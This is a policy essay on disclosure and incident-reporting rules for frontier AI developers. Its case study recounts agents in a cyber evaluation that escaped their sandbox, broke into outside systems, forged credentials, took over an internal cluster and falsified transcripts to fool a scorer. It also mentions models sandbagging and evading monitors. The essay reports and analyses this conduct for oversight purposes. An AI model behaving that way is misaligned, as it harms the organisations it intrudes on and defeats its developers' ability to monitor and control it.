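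Developers already publish some of this information. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training of new versions. Anthropic reported that staff using its Mythos Preview model were on average four times as productive, and that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model for alignment problems before using it widely inside the company. But each company chooses what to reveal, so outsiders can't easily compare the disclosures. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI systems do or how much computing power they receive for experiments they direct.

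Governance disclosures let a company point to a competitor with weaker rules as proof that its own are good enough. Comparison alone may therefore encourage companies to do only slightly better than their worst rival, which is a reason for regulators to set some minimum rules for internal use.

### The four priorities

Recognising that the full list would be costly, Charnock and colleagues select four disclosures that they think offer a large benefit with little burden or risk:

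1. Which alarming model behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them.
2. Broadly, how the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones.
3. Which safety measures apply to internal models.
4. What proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

They defend the first three disclosures mostly by arguing that companies could adopt them easily. The EU's Code already requires incident reports covering a model's whole life, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks already cover unusually capable internal models, and companies have begun to describe their safety measures anyway. But disclosing facts that companies already publish adds less than disclosing facts they have withheld.

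The argument for the first item is also weaker than it looks. Reporting an incident after it happens is different from saying in advance which behaviours would count as alarming. Saying so in advance is useful because the company can't adjust the plan afterwards. If the company has promised to suspend a model that disables its own monitoring, outsiders can check whether it kept that promise. The public version should name the behaviour and the response without explaining how the monitor detects it.

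The second item belongs on the list because outsiders can't test an internal model and need some idea of what it can do. But "broadly" lets companies be vague. "Our internal model is somewhat better at coding" could describe a small improvement or a system that replaces half the research staff. Common tests would help, and companies already report results on two of the tests that Charnock and colleagues suggest, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, when they release models. The best models may be close to the maximum score on these, though, so the tests would need replacing often. Detailed scores on research ability should go to the government first because of the concern about racing.

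The third of the four priority items, a list of safety measures, is the least informative because it shows that a monitor exists but not whether it works. The full table's question about how developers have tried to defeat their own safeguards would be a better priority. A company could publish how often its monitor missed planted violations without revealing which techniques evaded it.

The fourth is the strongest choice because errors or sabotage that nobody catches during training can pass into the next model. But a percentage can mislead. Suppose AI systems propose 2,000 changes a week and ten experts each spend 30 hours a week reviewing them. The company can truthfully report that experts review 100% of changes, even though they have an average of nine minutes for each. The percentage is more informative if the company also reports the number of changes, the time spent on each and the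 share that reviewers reject. Charnock and colleagues accept that such figures could expose gaps in oversight and might be better suited to private reports.

The four priorities leave out the tasks that internal models perform. This omission is harder to defend, because the question is in the full table and a company could answer it in a paragraph. Without the answer, readers can't tell whether weak monitoring affects a meeting summariser or a system that trains other models. The four priorities are a reasonable starting point for voluntary disclosure, but a law should also require companies to disclose these tasks and to provide evidence that their safeguards work instead of a list of them.

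### The proposal for reports on AI that builds AI

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed making major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to build new models. The aim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026), is to give federal officials a better view of a cycle in which AI helps build new AI, and which might accelerate. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reports that a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers at the time. Lau and colleagues report that the reworked FRONTIER Act would also cover developers' use of AI to build new models.

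*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026, gives a detailed version of such a rule. It would apply to developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would file a confidential report every quarter, plus another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it has automated its research. The rule is based on American securities law, under which public companies file quarterly accounts and report major events in between.

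The reports would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Companies could add estimates of how many researcher hours AI has replaced, but only as a supplement. This is sensible because computing systems record which jobs ran on which chips, while an estimate of hours saved depends on someone's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI.

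On human review, the blueprint asks for more than a percentage. It would test whether people can intervene before anyone uses the AI's output, whether they have time to assess each action given the volume and speed of that output, whether supervisors have enough information to check safety, and whether the review process gives people real control. The experts with nine minutes per change might not have enough time to assess each one, even though they review them all.

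The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation differs from Charnock and colleagues' proposal mainly on computing power. Charnock and colleagues leave it out of their priorities and warn that rivals could race if a shift towards internal research became public. The blueprint makes computing power central but keeps it confidential. The public would get summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus a yearly government report that combines all the companies. The blueprint's approach is better because officials need the figure most, though the combined report should come out after a delay. The two proposals aren't fully independent, since Charnock and colleagues thank Iskandar Haykel, the blueprint's main author, in their acknowledgements.

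The objection that such rules treat ordinary software work as a threat has force against a ban or a strict limit, but much less against a confidential report, because officials need the figures to find out whether the work is ordinary. In the Hyperdimensional blog post *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee points out that using AI to improve AI is a longstanding practice and worries about policies that "pathologize" it. He supports laws to keep humans in control of AI development but considers that a narrower problem.

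The same post describes how badly they need them. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Some critics replied that the public version of the report lacked rigour, partly because Anthropic had redacted so much, and others thought that faster spending on computing power explained the improvement. A regulator with regular figures on both computing power and automation could begin to separate their effects, which readers of a redacted report can't do.

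In his essay of 30 November, Amodei suggested measures that go beyond disclosure. Companies would assess risks before training or internally deploying an advanced model, and would possibly wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. In the example, a 90-day wait beginning on 1 June would end on 30 August. A regulator could enforce the wait only if the developer had to disclose when the model became usable and what work it had done since.

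### At release

By 1 November the public can test the model, and the developer has to publish information about it. At a minimum, California requires every frontier developer to give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less could comply on a single page, without describing any safety tests. Larger developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A developer can meet these duties in a system card.

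A full card goes much further, as OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 illustrates:

| Subject | Minimum for a large developer in California | What a full 2026 card can add |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | A summary of assessments and results | Individual tests and scores, including sixteen pages on biology for GPT-6.2 |
| Outside evaluation | How far evaluators were involved | A description of particular tests and what they found |
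| Safeguards | Steps taken under the framework | Weaknesses, such as GPT-6.2 becoming easier to trick past its refusals |
| Behaviour under test | No separate requirement | Signs that the model recognises tests |
| Ordinary capability | No requirement to report scores | Results in coding, research and other fields |

The extra detail is valuable because it includes bad news. A summary could truthfully state that GPT-6.2's safeguards were adequate overall without revealing that one aspect had become worse. The difference between the columns also shows how much of today's openness is voluntary. OpenAI could cut most of the right-hand column next year and might still comply with the law.

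Even a full card usually contains little about what went into the model. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that companies were most opaque about training data, training computing power, and use and impact after release. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a federal bill from March 2026, would address part of this by having the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers of high-impact models must tell the Commission and the public, including a summary of the training data, how they trained the model, and whether they collect users' data (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

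Developers also usually leave out the model's history of internal use. For example, OpenAI says that researchers used Codex to debug a training run, but not whether Codex changed anything without review or how long the company had been using it by then.

Cards also focus on the released version. Outsiders can learn how reliable a developer's training is from problems in earlier versions, such as the low refusal rate that SecureBio found while testing GPT-6.2 Astra, even if the developer fixes them. If a card reports only the final score, readers can't tell whether the first attempt worked or the fifth did.

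A model card describes the model as it was when the card was written. If the developer later adds tools or loosens a filter, the card can become misleading even if every sentence in it is true. California requires a new report for a substantially modified model, but smaller changes can add up even if none is substantial on its own.

Release is a good time to fill some of these gaps, because facts that were sensitive earlier are much less useful to rivals by then. The developer could publish the training dates, a rounded figure for computing power, the date of first internal use and the main tasks the model performed. It could also publish the capability it predicted in February alongside what it found. If its predictions are consistently too low, outsiders should give less weight to its assurances about the next model.

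### When reports are due

Internal use has no obvious reporting date, because the company keeps retraining the model and connecting it to new tools. California and New York require summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, though in California the developer may specify another reasonable schedule. A fixed date is easy to enforce, since the regulator knows when a report is late. A rule based on significant changes gives faster warning, but it depends on the developer noticing the change and admitting it is significant. Charnock and colleagues would require a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

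Suppose the developer files its quarterly report on 1 July. On 15 July it gives the model new tools and finds that it can complete research projects lasting several days, which it couldn't do before. Charnock and colleagues set no deadline for the report after a change, so the table borrows the four business days from Americans for Responsible Innovation:

| Rule | The developer recognises the jump | The developer misses the jump or calls it minor |
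|---|---|---|
| Report at release | 1 November, 109 days later | 1 November at the earliest |
| Report every quarter | 1 October, 78 days later | 1 October at the earliest |
| Report only significant changes | About 21 July | No report |
| Report a significant change or after 90 days | About 21 July | 29 September at the earliest |

The quarterly rule would let the developer use the stronger system for eleven weeks before telling anyone. The combined rule avoids that delay if the developer is honest and attentive, and otherwise works about as well as the quarterly one. A report on 21 July restarts the 90 days, so the next report is due by 19 October.

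The last column is marked "at the earliest" because a scheduled report doesn't help if the developer repeats the old assessment. The developer should have to rerun a few fixed tests for each scheduled report, so that the jump shows up in the scores whatever the developer thinks of it. Charnock and colleagues suggest something similar, with new benchmark scores for each major internal update or every 90 days. The same tests limit a weakness in the four-day deadline, which starts only when the developer discovers the change and so favours developers that rarely look.

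"Significant" also needs a definition. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal to require an update whenever a change invalidates the developer's last published safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument relied on the model being unable to work unsupervised for more than an hour, the new tools would clearly invalidate it. Charnock and colleagues would also require an update when the model takes on new kinds of privileged work, even if the old argument still holds. A vague safety case is hard to invalidate, so regulators could add triggers that leave less room for judgement, such as crossing a threshold in the company's framework, switching off a safeguard, or letting the share of changes that humans review fall by more than ten percentage points.

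Frequent reporting triggers could overwhelm both sides, and companies might rush their reports or argue that nothing important had changed. Under the same proposal, the length of a report would depend on how much risk had changed since the last one. A developer could confirm in one page that its previous assessment still holds, and write a full report only after a large increase in risk.

Fixed intervals also cover more progress as research accelerates. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, models there now improve roughly as much on well-specified tasks in 90 days as they did before in 180. Legislators could shorten the interval, but they would probably have to keep doing so, whereas a trigger based on capability adjusts by itself.

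Triggered reports should go to the government and not straight to the public. Rivals would learn from an unscheduled public notice that something important had happened, even if the developer redacted every detail. The public version can wait for the next scheduled report, which each company publishes whether or not it has news.

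## Reporting incidents

Developers can't schedule incident reports because incidents are unpredictable, so the rules must define in advance what counts as an incident and how soon a developer must report it. California's rules had their first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. State officials concluded that the law didn't require a report.

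The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents still exchanged messages through an internal server. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

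### Harm, near misses and hazards

Harm is injury, damage or loss that someone suffers. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because of luck or a safeguard. A hazard is a condition that makes harm possible, even if nothing has happened yet.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes a hazard, a near miss and a harm. The hazard was that many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one set of credentials for Artifactory, the server that supplied agents with software packages. From 9 July, agents planted a doctored file on that server under a trusted name, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it, so this was a near miss. The harm occurred at Hugging Face, where agents ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

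A law can require developers to report only harms, harms and near misses, or hazards as well. Suppose that the frontier developers together have 5 harms, 100 near misses and 2,000 hazards in a year, and that an agency can properly investigate 200 reports. If only harms are reportable, the agency can investigate all 5, but each report arrives after someone has been harmed. Adding near misses brings the total to 105, which the agency can still handle. Adding hazards brings it to 2,105, and the agency can investigate fewer than one in ten, so it may well overlook an important report.

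The best threshold for reporting depends on how many staff the agency has. The amount of detail can vary with the seriousness of the event. A developer could submit a full report on each harm, a page on each near miss, and a quarterly count of hazards by type. Near misses are harder to define than harms because someone has to judge what could have happened, and a developer will usually prefer to conclude that serious harm was unlikely.

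### Whether SB 53 covered the attack

Under the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any of these is a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold, as in the FRONTIER Act, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
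- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can cover a near miss, because the others require actual harm. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, for example, stealing a model's weights isn't reportable unless someone is hurt. The July attack caused no known injury and no known damage near $1 billion, so it would be reportable only if it met the conditions for deception.

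Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The statute's exclusion applies only to an evaluation designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas ExploitGym was designed to make models hack target programs. Some of the behaviour also began outside any evaluation. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get onto the internet through Artifactory, and by 26 May others had succeeded.

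There is also evidence of deception. Wijk and colleagues found that agents studied how to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. On 26 June, agents used a forged access token to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. OpenAI could reply that fooling a test scorer isn't the same as subverting the company's monitoring, but the forged token is harder to dismiss.

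OpenAI's best argument concerns the condition about catastrophic risk. The agents had a narrow aim, and breaking into a software company is far less harmful than killing 50 people. But the law's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control. OpenAI itself wrote that the agents had shown they could work together to attack well-defended systems. Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but not on the ground that the attack happened during an evaluation. He also spoke 16 days before the finding about falsified transcripts became public.

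Under the deception category, a developer must also decide whether its own model has become materially more dangerous, and it has a strong incentive to deny it. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Proposals to widen the law

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen their own cybersecurity throughout development.

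An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request could also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. This concern has some merit, because monitoring every training run would cost a small developer proportionally more. But a requirement to report incidents would add little cost for a developer that has none.

A bigger weakness is that the proposed wording focuses on other organisations. On 19 July agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. The wording might not cover this, because no outsider was the target. It also might not cover the message board that agents built inside OpenAI in May, which was one of the best early warnings of the July attack.

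A better trigger would be a model gaining access to a network, credential or system that its developer didn't intend it to have. Failed attempts wouldn't count, and a developer could file one report for many agents that exploited the same gap. If five developers each reported about 80 losses of control, roughly OpenAI's total, this trigger would produce about 400 reports, which a small specialist staff could sort.

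State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work wasn't finished. By September he was arguing that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, because it had several ways of triggering state action. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

Wiener is probably right about SB 1047. Its definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls, both of which fit the July attack. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a mass-casualty event or comparable disaster, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument as under SB 53. Wiener also had reasons to present the veto as a mistake, since he had written the bill and was running for Congress.

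### Six cases from 2026

The table gives the main dates for six cases. A dash marks a missing date.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July, first alert; 20 July, link to Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Four accounts on other services, used by the same agents (OpenAI) | About 9–13 July | By 28 July | Under way on 28 July | 28 July |
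| A German website (OpenAI) | May | — | — | 4 September, by Reuters |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | June | — | — | By 16 November |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | — | — | 30 July |
| A test of Google's Gemini | — | — | — | Confirmed in September |

The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report. Those for the four accounts come mostly from OpenAI's first public statement (OpenAI, 2026), which it updated on 28 July. Mission Local relays the Reuters report on the German website. California cites the Australian intrusion in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reports that Anthropic's intrusions happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

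Hugging Face detected the break-in to its systems and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, not knowing that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

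### How the deadlines would have applied

California's 15 days run from discovery. Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline as New York, and it runs from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to the National Law Review. The European Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Suppose that all these rules had been in force and had covered escapes from a test environment as well as the attack itself. The deadline would then have depended on which event counted as discovery:

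| What OpenAI knew | New York and Illinois | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees agents using a message board and the internet | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: responders trace suspicious activity to agents in ExploitGym | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: responders find that someone has taken over Artifactory | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

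If the reporting deadlines ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have met all of them by sending regulators what it told Hugging Face that day. If they ran from 27 June, New York, Illinois and the EU would have received a report more than a week before the break-in began on 11 July, but California's deadline would not have passed until the day after the break-in began.

An agency probably couldn't have understood the June report and intervened in time, but having to write it might have helped OpenAI itself. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board, which another team had seen in late May. Someone preparing a legal filing would have had a reason to ask other teams. The reporting deadline should therefore run from when any employee responsible for safety or security learns of the incident. Otherwise,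 a developer could delay reporting by keeping its leaders uninformed.

For the other cases, the public dates show only the earliest day a developer could have discovered the incident and still reported it on time. If Anthropic told regulators on 30 July, the day it told the public, it met the 72-hour deadline only if it discovered the intrusions on or after 27 July. The corresponding dates are 25 July for the European deadline and 15 July for California's. A developer that noticed an April intrusion immediately but waited until 30 July to report it would have missed even California's deadline by more than two months.

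If OpenAI noticed the intrusions when they happened, California's deadline would have passed by 15 June for the German one and by 15 July for the Australian one. If Google knew about the Gemini incident before 17 August, a first report in September would have been late everywhere. We can't tell from the public disclosure dates whether these developers told officials earlier in confidence.

### Who needs which facts first

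Victims need only a few facts, but they need them within hours. Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents had, which servers they had reached and whom to call at OpenAI, but not why the agents had attacked.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to notify victims. Its 15-day reports go to Cal OES, and its 24-hour notices go to a suitable public authority. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED notes, but a hacked company may not know about the attack. A developer should have to warn the victim as soon as it has good reason to believe that its model entered the victim's system. This rule would have changed little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI notified the company the day it linked its model to the intrusion. It could matter more to a small website owner or an individual account holder, who is less likely to spot an intruder.

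Regulators need to know within a few days whether the incident is over, who else may be exposed and whether the model is still running. OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym tests soon after the 19 July alert, but it didn't stop all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July. An official who had the facts on 20 July could have asked why OpenAI hadn't yet done so.

Other developers need a general description of the failure so they can search their own logs. A description such as "Agents left messages for one another on a shared package server" is enough for that and gives attackers little help. The details of the flaw should go first to the company that can fix it. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about one vulnerability on 6 July. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July referred only to third-party software, and the company did not name Artifactory until a week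 later. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. This timing suggests that one company's disclosure may lead others to look for the same problem or admit to it.

The public can wait longer for a full explanation, because most people can't act on it in the first week. They should still hear promptly that an incident happened, because otherwise the developer can delay the announcement until a convenient moment.

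### How early accounts went wrong

Several early statements about the attack were incomplete or wrong. On 21 July OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release", but a week later it clarified that the model was a research prototype never intended for release. It also said the agents had broken in to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that many agents could already work out the answers, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer would judge them. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. In reasoning that OpenAI published in August, an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before continuing.

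The investigators also made mistakes. They first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a joint project. They learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

The chance that some details will need correcting is not a good reason to delay the first report. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that public reporting fails when a claim is changed silently, not when a dated correction is published. A first report should separate what the developer has confirmed from what it suspects, and leave motives for later. Under SB 53, a developer who learns more "may" file an amended report. The law should require one, at least when the new facts make the incident look more serious.

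### What the August reports revealed and left out

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). Together they disclosed far more than SB 53 requires, which is the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use.

OpenAI's report is valuable mainly because it includes embarrassing facts. After the 27 June alert, responders traced the activity to agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after finding that someone had taken over the server. Axios put these missed warnings in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

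The report and OpenAI's accompanying summary also include findings that other developers can act on. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer could reduce the danger by removing impossible tasks or letting agents give up without penalty.

OpenAI's claims about its improvements are less informative. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but a company that knows how an attack unfolded can easily build a monitor that would have caught it. Testing the monitor on attacks its designers haven't seen would be more useful.

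Wijk and colleagues gave an outside interpretation of the agents' behaviour, which OpenAI's report couldn't provide. They worked at OpenAI for six days and drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. This was too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their private report quoted over 100 passages of reasoning from the agents they were studying, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

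OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first escapes in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope, and the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published, so their analysis doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of how its staff responded.

Some of OpenAI's omissions are reasonable. It calls one affected company "Organization 1", which protects a victim without hiding what happened. But it doesn't explain why the team that saw the message board in May didn't alert the right people, or why on-call staff let the test continue in June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The outside investigators weren't allowed to examine this, so neither report explains why staff responded as they did, which matters most for judging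 OpenAI's management.

According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full independent investigation of an AI incident could take weeks or months, but that a narrower early one could supply the basic facts sooner. A law could similarly require a short notice within 72 hours and a fuller report after, say, 90 days. The law should require the fuller report to cover who first noticed the problem, whom they told, and who decided to let the work continue.

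## Checking that disclosures are true

A developer that has to report its own failures has a reason to make them look smaller. It can lie, mention only the facts that suit it, or word its promises so vaguely that nothing it does could break them. Laws against false statements work well against lies but much less well against selective reporting and vague promises.

### False, selective and vague disclosure

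Suppose a developer plants 100 violations to test its internal monitoring, and the monitoring misses 40. Reporting that it missed 10 would be false. If 30 of the violations were attempts to steal passwords and the monitoring caught them all, reporting only that result would be true but selective. The developer could also promise to monitor its models "with appropriate methods", which is too vague to break however many violations the monitoring misses.

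Illinois's law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, according to the National Law Review. California's SB 53 has nearly the same ban. Both clearly cover the invented figure. The word "misleading" should also cover the password result if it gives readers the wrong idea of how well the monitoring works overall. But both laws excuse statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and the developer could say it thought password theft mattered most. An investigator would probably need the company's internal messages to disprove that claim.

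A ban on false statements doesn't cover vague promises, because no fact contradicts them. Consumer protection law may go a little further. California is suing OpenAI over its safety promises and also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices at issue, the Associated Press reports. It would be simpler to prevent vagueness by requiring each promise in a framework to name a test, a date and a result that would count as failure.

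Even a clear ban deters lying only if someone can discover the lie. With a maximum fine of $1 million and a 10% chance of discovery, a company that lies faces an expected fine of at most $100,000.

### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not assigned the risk tiers it had promised to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

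SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it wrote. OpenAI's official framework under that law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which means that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The table compares the framework's wording with what OpenAI published for Astra, including the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

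| What OpenAI wrote in the framework | What OpenAI published with Astra |
|---|---|
| It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | No tier for any of the four risks, according to Forlini |
| It reviews the tiers for each risk before accepting whatever risk remains | Ratings under a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, including "Critical" for cyber capability |
| It publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch | Results on alignment and on evading monitoring, but no section on loss of control as such, according to Forlini |

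OpenAI's change log for the card lists six revisions up to 29 September, and none of them adds tiers.

The missing tier matters because Astra's results seem to fall near a boundary. Under the framework, a Tier 2 model for loss of control performs complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI reports in the card that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when pushed to, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI thinks evading monitors "sometimes" is reliable enough for Tier 2.

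OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to severe risks, while the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations. The newer framework's wording gives OpenAI a reasonable defence, because it contains no express promise to publish a tier, sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory".

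The reply still leaves a gap because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it makes under its framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra's loss-of-control risk under the framework, it had to publish a summary of the result. If it didn't assess that risk, it may have violated the framework. OpenAI could answer that its alignment results are the summary, and a court might agree.

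No official appears to have announced a finding either way. The California Department of Justice said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws, but it did not mention this allegation. The state's November lawsuit relies on older laws.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released without certain extra safeguards. OpenAI rejected the complaint but conceded that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). It said in the model's safety report that the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI thus published its interpretation of the rule in the same report that relied on it. A regulator could prevent this by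 holding developers to the published wording until they amend it, and by applying amendments only to later models.

Checking whether a required document exists is much easier than checking whether it is true. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that The Midas Project has argued that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have broken California's law by failing to publish transparency reports. Anyone can look for those reports on the company's website.

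### Five ways to check a claim

| Method | What it can establish | Access it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Whether a developer's conclusion follows from its evidence | The unredacted report and the material behind it | The developer supplies only helpful evidence |
| Direct model tests | What one version of a model does under test | The model, ideally with and without safeguards | The tests come too early, or the model behaves differently elsewhere |
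| Audit | Whether the company followed its own rules and the law | Records, staff and internal controls | The auditor is lenient, or the rules are weak |
| Embedded evaluators | How staff train, test and use models from day to day | Internal systems and conversations for months | The developer narrows the scope or controls publication |
| Whistleblowers | Facts that the company hid or outsiders never asked about | Only what the employee's job already provides | Employees fear dismissal, or know only part of the story |

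A reviewer who can read a company's unpublished documents can notice when a confident conclusion has little evidence to support it. For METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared non-public material supporting its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. But a reviewer who sees only the documents a company selects can't rule out that it withheld others that matter.

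A reviewer can check a developer's disclosures more reliably by choosing which test logs to see. Suppose 20 of a developer's 200 test logs show serious failures. If the developer chooses ten logs to share, it can avoid all 20. If the reviewer chooses ten at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 66%, and with thirty logs it is about 97%. Random sampling works only if the list of logs is complete, so the reviewer also needs some access to the system that creates the logs.

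An evaluator who tests a model directly doesn't have to rely on the developer's records, but does have to test the version that the public will use. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't verify the final version's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). SecureBio's later work on GPT-6.2 avoided this gap because OpenAI gave SecureBio updated versions before release.

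Tests also provide little evidence about situations that evaluators didn't try, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In the same report, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex, because groups of agents introduce more sources of variation than a single model. Direct tests are therefore better at proving that a model has a dangerous ability than at proving that it is safe.

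### METR's review of four companies

In the widest outside check so far, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which the public couldn't use, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company provided its model's raw written reasoning and non-public information about the model's abilities, its use inside the company, how staff monitored it and the pace of progress.

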